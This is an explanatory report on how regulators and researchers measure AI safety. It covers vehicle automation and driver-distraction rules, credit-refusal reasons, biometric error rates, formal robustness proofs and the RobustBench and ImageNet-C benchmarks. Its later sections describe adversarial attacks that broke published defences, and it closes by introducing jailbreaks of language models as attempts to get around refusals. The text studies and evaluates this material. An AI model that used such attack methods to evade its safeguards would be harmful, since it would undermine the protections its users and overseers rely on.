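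The test measures whether the cars collide, so its link to harm is unusually direct. It consists of a set of track scenarios, and the authority must include difficult ones, where gentle braking would not be enough. The authority must also consider unavoidable collisions, where the manufacturer shows that the system does not unreasonably change its strategy.

The operating domain, the conditions in which the system is specified to work, keeps the list of scenarios short. The car may drive itself only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier or similar separation from oncoming traffic. The regulation's guidance on critical traffic can therefore concentrate on three events: another vehicle cuts in, moves out of the lane to reveal an obstacle, or brakes suddenly.

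The rules set fewer numerical requirements for less typical situations. If a pedestrian crosses in front of the car at up to 5 km/h, the system must avoid a collision when the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h. At higher car speeds, it only needs "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". The rules set no maximum crash rate for cars on the road, but manufacturers must monitor and report critical incidents.

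### Eyes off the road

EU law also requires vehicles to warn distracted drivers, and has applied this to new vehicle types since July 2024 and to all new vehicles since July 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) define distraction by where the driver is looking, for how long and how fast the vehicle is moving. The rule covers looking at roughly anything more than 30 degrees below eye level, such as the driver's lap or a low screen. The warning must come after at most 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and after at most 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Manufacturers get another 1.5 seconds for certain difficult conditions.

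At 50 km/h the driver may look down for 3.5 seconds, during which the car covers 49 metres. At 49 km/h the limit is 6 seconds, and the car covers 82 metres. The limits therefore don't follow from a single safe distance, although any fixed threshold produces a jump like this.

The test needs only one driver, who by default wears no glasses or hat and has no beard. The driver looks at up to 14 places, including each knee, the glove box and the gear shifter, once at a lower speed and once at a higher speed. The system misses a place if it gives no warning within 6.5 seconds at the lower speed or 4 seconds at the higher speed, including half a second for measurement error. Testers retest a missed place up to twice, and the system fails the whole test only if it misses the same place all three times.

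This method is good at finding a place the camera cannot see, but poor at finding occasional misses. A system that missed one glance in five at random would miss three times in a row only 0.8% of the time, and would pass all 28 measurements about 80% of the time. The retests allow for test drivers' mistakes, but also make the pass mark much easier to reach than it looks.

The European Commission requires the manufacturer to "minimise" false alarms but sets no numerical limit. This matters because drivers may switch the warnings off, although the warnings come back on when the car is next started. The manufacturer must also supply evidence from tests on people who represent the driving population, but the annexes set no minimum number of participants or minimum success rate.

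The European Commission's *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems* gives an estimate that distraction causes between 10% and 30% of crashes in Europe. In their advice to the Commission, *Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction warning systems*, Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues (2022) found no conclusive evidence that any single number of seconds marks where distraction becomes dangerous. Some of the literature pointed to limits as strict as 2 seconds, but manufacturers were still struggling to make their systems reliable at longer ones. The final 3.5-second limit looks more like a compromise with the available technology than one derived from crash risk.

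Laxton and colleagues also concluded that they could not yet propose an official test covering a wide enough range of people, and recommended spot checks instead. They describe, however, guidelines from the US road safety agency NHTSA that set a pass mark for human behaviour. To decide whether a task on a car's screen is safe to do while driving, testers record how 24 people glance away from the road. At least 21 of them must meet three limits: no more than 15% of their glances last over 2 seconds, the average glance lasts at most 2 seconds, and the glances total at most 12 seconds. Because this test defines the group of people, it is close to what a standard for human oversight would need, but Laxton and colleagues caution that the evidence behind the guidelines is unclear.

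The EU limits are nevertheless spreading. In March 2026, UN members voted 35 to none to adopt a regulation based on them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules.

### A safety case for driverless cars

The UN's vehicle forum took a different approach to cars that need no driver. It adopted the first global rules for them on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are based on a safety case, the motor industry's term for an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

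According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told a UN session in March that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, also found no single performance figure that every vehicle had to reach. The evidence still includes testing, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and tests in real traffic.

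A driverless taxi might have to deal with cyclists, roadworks and a police officer directing traffic, and another manufacturer's taxis may operate in a different city and climate. A list of scenarios as short as the one for motorways would leave most of the risk untested. A safety case can cover hazards missing from any list, but authorities have to judge whether its argument is good enough, and they could reasonably disagree. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* welcomes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, but warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

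### Reasons for refusing credit

An older and simpler rule covers explainability. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. A lender cannot just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low.

The official commentary on Regulation B, which guides lenders on how to comply, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It cites no experiment to support that figure. It is stricter about accuracy, making faithfulness a legal requirement. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

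The commentary describes two methods for finding the reasons when a lender uses a points system. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The other uses the average of all applicants. In both, the factors with the largest shortfalls are the principal reasons.

In an invented example, an applicant gets 12 points for payment history, 8 for length of credit record and 20 for income:

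| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 12 | 30 | 18 | 24 | 12 |
| Length of credit record | 8 | 18 | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| Income | 20 | 22 | 2 | 21 | 1 |

Both methods pick out payment history and length of record but rank them differently. Either method is acceptable, so if a lender gave only one reason, that reason would depend on which method it used.

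So examiners have a measured quantity (the shortfall) and a test method they can repeat. The pass mark is partly numerical at best, because the commentary also accepts any other method with "substantially similar" results and does not define how similar the results must be. Comparing shortfalls works because a points system adds up separate scores. In a machine-learning model, the effect of income may depend on the age of the account and many other factors, so there may be no single shortfall to compare.

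Regulation B also includes no measure of whether the stated reasons help the applicant. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so an accurate reason such as "length of residence" may still leave the person not knowing what to do next.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on how the duty to give specific reasons applies to AI. In May 2022 it stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In September 2023 it added that a lender may not just tick the closest item on a sample form if that item isn't the real reason. Circulars are guidance, which the Bureau can drop without amending the regulation, and it withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The duty doesn't depend on the circulars, because it is in the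 regulation, which has no exception for complex models.

### Counting false matches

Biometric systems have some of the clearest performance measures in AI. ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for testing them, defines two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between samples from different people that the system wrongly accepts as matches. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between samples from the same person that it wrongly rejects. Testers collect samples from people whose identities they know, compare the samples and count the errors.

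The standard includes rules of thumb for test size. The "rule of 3" is a shortcut for the calculation behind the foggy road images. After N independent comparisons without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/N. Under the "rule of 30", a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one.

Organisations that rely on biometrics can set a pass mark, although ISO/IEC 19795-1 does not. The 2017 edition of the US government's digital identity guideline, NIST SP 800-63B, required a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 or better for systems that help a person log in. To support a claim that a system meets this rate, a tester would need about 3,000 independent comparisons without a false match. Thousands of comparisons among the same few volunteers would not count, because they are not independent.

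These numbers are possible because the task is narrow and the tester knows the right answer. But each number applies only to a particular use. A false match rate of 1 in 1,000 may be tolerable when a thief gets one attempt at a stolen phone. If the police compare one face with a database of 10,000 people, the same rate produces about ten false matches per search. The measured rate also depends on the lighting, the camera and the people in the test, so it may not hold at a badly lit station entrance.

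A buyer also needs to limit the false match rate and the false non-match rate at once, because any real system can reduce one by increasing the other. A system that rejects everyone, for example, has a false match rate of zero.

### Aircraft and car components

Aviation and the car industry have no such general pass mark for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. Under this guidance, a developer defines the operating domain, shows that the training and test data represent it, and quantifies how well the model can be expected to perform on new data.

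Aviation already has a strict number at the aircraft level. A failure that would be catastrophic for a large aeroplane must be extremely improbable, which the certification guidance puts at less than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Testing alone cannot show that a machine-learning component is this reliable, because under the rule of 3 it would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. In its paper, EASA asks for performance targets and evidence but gives no formula for converting a model's error rate on test images into a failure rate for an aircraft.

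Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, engineers start from what the vehicle has to do safely, derive requirements for the AI component and gather the evidence in an assurance case. For a camera that detects pedestrians, they would have to choose the acceptable miss rate themselves.

They would also have to choose the conditions it applies to, because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose 2% of the test images show rain at night. The camera could miss 40% of the pedestrians in those images and 0.2% in the others, and its overall miss rate would be only about 1%.

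## Mathematical proofs of robustness

Certified robustness means a proof that no perturbation within a stated set changes the model's output. The proof covers every input those perturbations can produce, including inputs nobody has tried, while a test like the one for the pedestrian camera covers only the images in the test set. Such a proof is therefore the strongest evidence available for any of the three properties.

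Most of these proofs concern local robustness. A model is locally robust at an input x, such as a photograph, if it predicts the same class for every input x′ within a given distance r of x.

There are two common ways to measure the distance. One is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a radius of 2/255 lets every value move by up to two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The other is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many.

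### Bounding outputs and splitting cases

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. The simplest kind works through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could output for any input in the set. If these values show that the predicted class always scores highest, the verifier has a proof.

In an invented example, a network has one input x, which may vary between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The first outputs x when x is positive, the second outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The predicted class leads its rival by 1.5 minus the sum of the two outputs. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so these bounds guarantee only that the lead is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. A negative lead would mean that the prediction had changed, so the result is inconclusive.

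In fact the prediction is safe, because x cannot be positive and negative at once. An exact search finds this by checking two cases separately. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the lead is at least 0.5. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the lead is again at least 0.5.

Tighter bounds can sometimes avoid the split. The first neuron's output is at most (1 + x)/2, and the second's is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels out and the total is at most 1, which also gives a lead of at least 0.5.

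A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and each neuron whose state is undecided may double the number of cases to check. Ten undecided neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on exact search.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made exact search practical for networks about ten times larger than before. According to the summary in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver temporarily allows a neuron's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatches. It splits a neuron into two cases only when necessary. Today's best verifiers combine the two approaches, starting with bounds and splitting neurons where the bounds are too loose.

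### A vote among noisy copies

Verifiers have to trace the network's internal calculations, which becomes harder as the network grows. Randomised smoothing avoids this by using only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the network classify them and takes the most common class. The noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, not to the network on its own.

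Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the largest radius that can be proved from the votes. Suppose the network labels at least a share p of the noisy copies "cat", and an attacker then shifts the image by a distance d. The noisy copies then scatter around the shifted image, and nobody knows how the network will label all of them.

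The proof therefore assumes the worst case consistent with p, in which a flat boundary separates the "cat" region from everything else and the attacker pushes the image straight towards it. Only the noise in that direction matters. A share p of the noisy copies of the original image falls short of the boundary, so the boundary must lie σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from that image. The inverse normal function, Φ⁻¹, converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations.

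The shift moves the centre of the noisy copies towards the boundary by d. "Cat" keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, where half the copies fall on each side. The certified radius is therefore

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

provided that p is more than one half. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16. After a shift of 1.0, "cat" would still get at least 63% of the votes.

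Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies. If the network classifies about 99,100 of them as "cat", the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, so the certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The sample size also limits the certified radius, which at σ = 0.5 would be about 1.9 even if all 100,000 copies agreed.

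The radius of 1.16 is a straight-line distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Within that radius, an attacker could turn one value from black to white, change 100 values by about 30 brightness steps each, or change 1,000 values by about 9 steps each. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attacker who changed them all equally could change each by less than one step. Brightening the whole image by a single step, which nobody would notice, is a distance of 1.52, so the certificate doesn't cover it, although the classifier may well still classify the image correctly.

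In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had shown to work on ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, with proof that no change within a given radius alters the label. It was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. Ordinary accuracy was 67% for the classifier used at a radius of 0.5 and 44% for the one used at 3.0. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

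### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The best recent comparison of verifiers is an annual competition, whose latest results appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eleven teams entered 13 tools. Eight teams entered the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

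Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample (an input that breaks the property, taken from the set). It loses 150 points for a wrong result.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that one of the organisers entered as a baseline solved 46%. Researchers propose the tasks and the participants vote on which ones belong in the main track, so the winner's score doesn't show that verifiers can handle 94% of the AI systems in use.

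The networks are mostly small. Those for aircraft collision avoidance have about 13,000 parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million, but it accounts for only 18 tasks, and some of these allow changes to just one pixel. The competition also includes vision transformers, which share their basic design with large language models. The team that proposed these networks reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible, leaving at most 76,000 parameters. The reduced networks correctly classify only about 60% of ordinary test images into ten classes.

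One of the tools offers a statistical method that scales better to larger networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen whose subtitle describes it as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

Kaulen contributed tasks from six image classifiers that he had trained to be easy to certify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The last column counts the unresolved images as certified, which gives the highest certified accuracy that more computing time could produce.

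| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
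| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

In the first two rows, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide network has so many unresolved images that it could be more robust. Two laboratories with different time limits could therefore report different certified accuracies for the same network, and might even rank the two networks differently. A standard based on certified accuracy would have to specify the verifier, the hardware and the time limit as well as the radius.

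### Errors in the proofs

A proof can be wrong if the program that produces it makes errors. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, the fourth-place tool had 94, and another tool had 955. The developer of that last tool attributed many of its invalid counterexamples to a late bug. The runner-up had none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months.

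These counts may miss some false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some tasks have known answers because researchers built them to catch faulty verifiers. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. A certification body would then no longer have to trust the manufacturer's verifier.

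Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds them. Because of this rounding, an input very close to the boundary between two classes can satisfy the property on one machine and break it on another. The organisers therefore specified one software version and platform, which makes the results reproducible but doesn't guarantee that they hold on the chip used in the finished product.

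### What the ISO standard takes from this work

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), gives developers a method for using mathematical proofs to assess robustness. The developer describes the network mathematically, states the requirement as a formula and runs a verifier, which returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

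The standard defines "stability" as the property that the output should remain the same across a set of inputs. A developer who claims it must define at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property. Networks can be compared accurately only if they perform the same task and the developer tests the same property on the same set of inputs. Certified accuracy of 66% at a radius of 2/255 is therefore not directly comparable with 35% at 8/255, because the two radii define different sets of inputs.

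These rules define a quantity to measure and most of a test method. They would prevent a provider from advertising a "certified robust" product without stating what the certificate covers. But the clause on stability sets no minimum radius and no share of test inputs for which the proof must succeed, so the pass mark has to come from elsewhere.

### What a proof leaves open

ISO/IEC warns that a local guarantee doesn't extend to other samples, so a proof about one photograph of a pedestrian doesn't cover the next. Certified accuracy summarises many such proofs, but like any statistic from a test set, it is subject to sampling error and to the risk that the test images are unrepresentative. A fast enough verifier could also check each new image as it arrives, but nobody would yet know the correct label.

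A local proof of robustness doesn't show that the original answer was right. If a tumour-detection program misses a tumour in a scan, a verifier may prove that the program also misses it under every small perturbation of that scan. A program that labelled every scan "healthy" would be locally robust at any radius.

The hardest problem is whether the set contains the disturbances that occur in practice. The changes that Tamponi and colleagues list for CT scans, such as a different scanner or radiation dose, can alter every pixel at once. A radius large enough to include them can also include images on which the program should change its answer. Suppose a new scanner brightens a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels by 10 steps, a straight-line distance of about 8.8. A change of only 3.9 could erase a tumour that covers 20 by 20 pixels and differs from its surroundings by 50 steps. Any radius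 that covered the new scanner would therefore also cover images with no tumour left.

Researchers have tried to define sets that match real disturbances more closely. One group of tasks in the competition covers a realistic hazard, the movement of a robot's camera indoors, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second neural network to generate distorted images, so the proof covers only the distortions this network can produce.

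The competition's language tasks have a similar weakness. One example is detecting whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters then assigns the list to a category. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, found the smallest box containing the resulting lists, and ran the verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Such a proof covers the classifier but not the language model, and a user's own rewording might fall outside the box.

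### When the set matches the hazard

Defenders of formal proofs can reply that these problems arise mostly with images and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. In a control system, each input may be a physical quantity such as speed or distance, and engineers can describe dangerous situations directly.

Aircraft collision avoidance is the standard example. The ACAS Xu prototype, on which Katz and colleagues tested their solver, uses 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and scores five possible turn advisories. An engineer could require that, for all distances and speeds within given ranges, the network never outputs "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

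A proof of this property covers every situation in the ranges, not just a sample of test cases. It also rules out a particular wrong answer, so the network can't pass by being consistently wrong. ISO/IEC calls such properties global and gives collision avoidance as a case where developers can specify them. Verification has become faster. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished, while the 2026 competition allowed under two minutes for each.

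The competition includes other tasks of this kind. In one, the verifier has to prove that a neural network can stabilise a small drone. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that must keep falling until the drone settles. Another group of tasks covers nine control problems and requires a proof that a system starting in a safe state will always remain in one. Here the verifier has to consider every state within fixed limits, not just states near a few examples.

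Even local proofs can be useful when the inputs are sensor readings. The manufacturer Collins Aerospace supplied networks that predict how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some tasks require the prediction to stay stable when 2 to 16 inputs are off by 5% to 40%. An engineer could compare these percentages with the known error of a real sensor, which is much harder with a distance in pixel space.

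For these uses the reply is convincing, and the property itself is the pass mark. A proof can also rule out a specified kind of wrong advice without any test flights, whereas no feasible number of flights could confirm that a system meets aviation's limit on catastrophic failures.

Whether these proofs help prevent harm still depends on how well the mathematics describes the machine. In the drone task, a small neural network approximates the drone's physics, and the stability proof applies only to that approximation. A gust of wind or a damaged rotor could make the real drone behave differently. The collision-avoidance proof likewise assumes that the five input numbers are correct. If a faulty sensor reports the other aircraft as two kilometres farther away than it is, the network may respond exactly as proved and still give dangerous advice.

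## Benchmark tests of robustness

Most AI systems cannot be proved robust, because the network is too large or the relevant disturbances have no mathematical description. Testers instead have to disturb a sample of inputs and count the errors. A benchmark fixes the inputs, the disturbances and the scoring so that laboratories can compare their results.

### Fog, blur and noise

ImageNet-C tests image classifiers against accidental disturbances. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* and built it by degrading ImageNet photographs in 15 ways. Three are kinds of noise, such as the grain in a photo taken in low light. Four are kinds of blur, including motion blur and the view through frosted glass. The four weather corruptions are snow, frost, fog and changed brightness, and the four digital ones are changed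 contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 degraded versions of every photograph.

Fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so the raw error rates for the two aren't comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on the same corruption:

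corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

E₁ to E₅ are the tested network's error rates at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error is the average of (E₁ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + … + A₅) over the 15 corruptions, so AlexNet scores 100%.

In an invented example, AlexNet misclassifies 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the images as the fog thickens, for a total of 350. A newer network misclassifies 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 70%, for a total of 210, so its corruption error is 210/350, or 60%. But the newer network may just be better at classifying images in any weather. If it misclassifies 10% of the clear images and AlexNet 40%, the fog has added 160 points to the newer network's total and 150 to AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative version of the score, which subtracts the errors on clear images first. The newer network's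 relative score is 160/150, or 107%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%.

Some of their results, in per cent, are:

| Network | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error | Brightness | Fog | Frosted glass | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 75 | 84 | 99 | 107 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 69 | 78 | 91 | 80 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 57 | 66 | 89 | 77 |

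VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are almost equally accurate on clean images, but VGG-11 is much less accurate on pixelated ones. The benchmark therefore reveals differences that accuracy on clean images does not. ResNet-50 makes 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, but its mean corruption error is only 23% lower. On the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found no real progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

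Their formal definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world, but the benchmark counts all 15 equally. Fog affects a motorway camera far more often than frosted glass does, so a carmaker would need different weights. Laboratories also have to prepare the images in the same way, but *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, a 2020 paper that uses the benchmark, notes that researchers have used slightly different procedures.

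### Searching for the worst case

Fog affects images regardless of the classifier's weaknesses, whereas an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so testers run programs that search for a perturbation that causes an error. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after this search.

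*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks models by this measure. It assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by up to 4/255 for ImageNet. A separate CIFAR-10 ranking instead limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images to 0.5.

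AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model. Two use the network's gradient, which indicates how small changes to each pixel would affect the output. Another searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and the last uses only the network's outputs. Each attack after the first runs only on the images that the model still classified correctly under the earlier ones.

The resulting score is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A successful search proves that the model isn't robust on that image, but a failed search may have missed a harmful perturbation. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and AutoAttack makes it misclassify 300 of those, for a score of 60%. If a new attack succeeds on another 50, the score falls to 55%. A new attack can't raise the score, because the first 300 failures still count.

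The developers of one model in the ranking had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Its gradient-free attack lowered the score by more than 10 points after the other attacks had finished, which suggested that something was obstructing the gradient-based searches. When Croce and colleagues ran the gradient-free attack from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning when it detects this pattern.

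RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that make random choices and models that run an optimisation while classifying an image, because standard attacks often fail on them even when they aren't robust. The rule about randomness also excludes randomised smoothing, even though it comes with a proof of robustness. These exclusions make the ranking more reliable, but a regulator would have to test any model a provider wants to sell, including the kinds RobustBench excludes.

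### Defences that failed when others tested them

The exclusions reflect a long record of failed defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The defences' developers had claimed, but not proved, that all nine were robust against an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

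Seven of the defences worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, but the harmful perturbations still existed. Athalye and colleagues got around this and completely broke six of the seven, within the perturbation limits the defences' developers had set. Used on their own, these six defences had accuracies between 0% and 9% under attack. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on a simple set of handwritten digits.

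The two remaining defences used adversarial training, in which developers train the network on attacked images until it classifies them correctly. They kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack. Refined versions of adversarial training later led the RobustBench rankings.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen more published defences, even though the developers had attempted adaptive tests themselves. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that such tests cannot be automated. The result of an adaptive test depends on the tester's skill, whereas two engineers who calculate the failure rate of a saw's door stop should get the same answer.

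Some signs of a faulty test are easier to check. As Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker with full knowledge of the model should do at least as well as one with less. Allowing larger changes to the input should never make attacks less successful, and with no limit on the changes, every attack should succeed. A test laboratory could require these checks without inventing a new attack.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) summarises the record since then and concludes that no current defence combines provable guarantees, scalability to large models and practical robustness against the relevant range of attacks.

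### The leading scores

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers in July 2026. The newest of the 186 models dated from 2024. The table gives the leading model in each ranking, and its last column gives the best accuracy of any ordinary classifier on undisturbed images.

| Images and permitted change | Leader's ordinary accuracy | Leader's accuracy under attack | Best ordinary classifier |
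|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, distance of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All four leaders use a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after training. On ImageNet it raised accuracy under attack from 59.56% to 62.12%. Because these scores are upper bounds, the increase shows only that AutoAttack found fewer failures. A verifier also proved a lower bound for the networks that Kaulen trained, but the CIFAR-10 leader, which scored 75.28%, has no such bound.

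Adversarial training makes a large difference to robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports in its appendix that nearly all models trained without it fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Robust models make more errors on ordinary images. The ImageNet leader gets 21.2% of undisturbed photographs wrong, compared with 9% for the best ordinary classifier. Part of that difference comes from the design of the networks, but robust ImageNet models are still, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. The extra errors may be acceptable in a system that people have a motive to attack. For a tumour-detection program that nobody is likely to attack, requiring a minimum accuracy under attack could lead to more missed tumours.

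Some researchers also doubt that AutoAttack resembles a real threat. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple programs can detect its 8/255 perturbations almost perfectly, and that the attack becomes less effective as image resolution increases. The argument about detection assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector. In earlier work, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined.

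The limits on pixel values leave out other kinds of attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) presented an attack that changes only a small number of pixels. On ImageNet models, it lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 13.9 points more than an earlier attack of the same kind. The same models would therefore score lower when tested with the new attack, even though they had not become less robust.

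### Whether scores predict behaviour on new images

Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on corrupted images, a newly collected set of similar images, and images from a different source. Models with higher accuracy under attack tended to do better on all three. This is some evidence that the benchmark measures more than resistance to artificial attacks.

This evidence is weak, however, because the models with higher accuracy under attack often had higher ordinary accuracy too, and a better model may do better on every test. Researchers would have to compare models with the same ordinary accuracy to find out whether the robustness score adds information beyond ordinary accuracy. Results on small pictures of animals and vehicles are also a poor guide to how a medical program will perform with a new scanner.

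In the same analysis, however, models trained to resist changes in pixel values were generally worse at recognising that an image belonged to none of their classes. Such a model could leave an overseer worse off if they rely on warnings about unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy under attack also varied widely between classes and was particularly low for deer.

Croce and colleagues warn that a good benchmark score does not guarantee safety in real use. ImageNet-C and RobustBench each provide a measured quantity and a test method, but neither relates a score to a rate of injury or other harm.

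### Attack success rates for language models

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around the refusal. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce an unsafe response. This rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, who judges the responses and how much effort goes into the attack.

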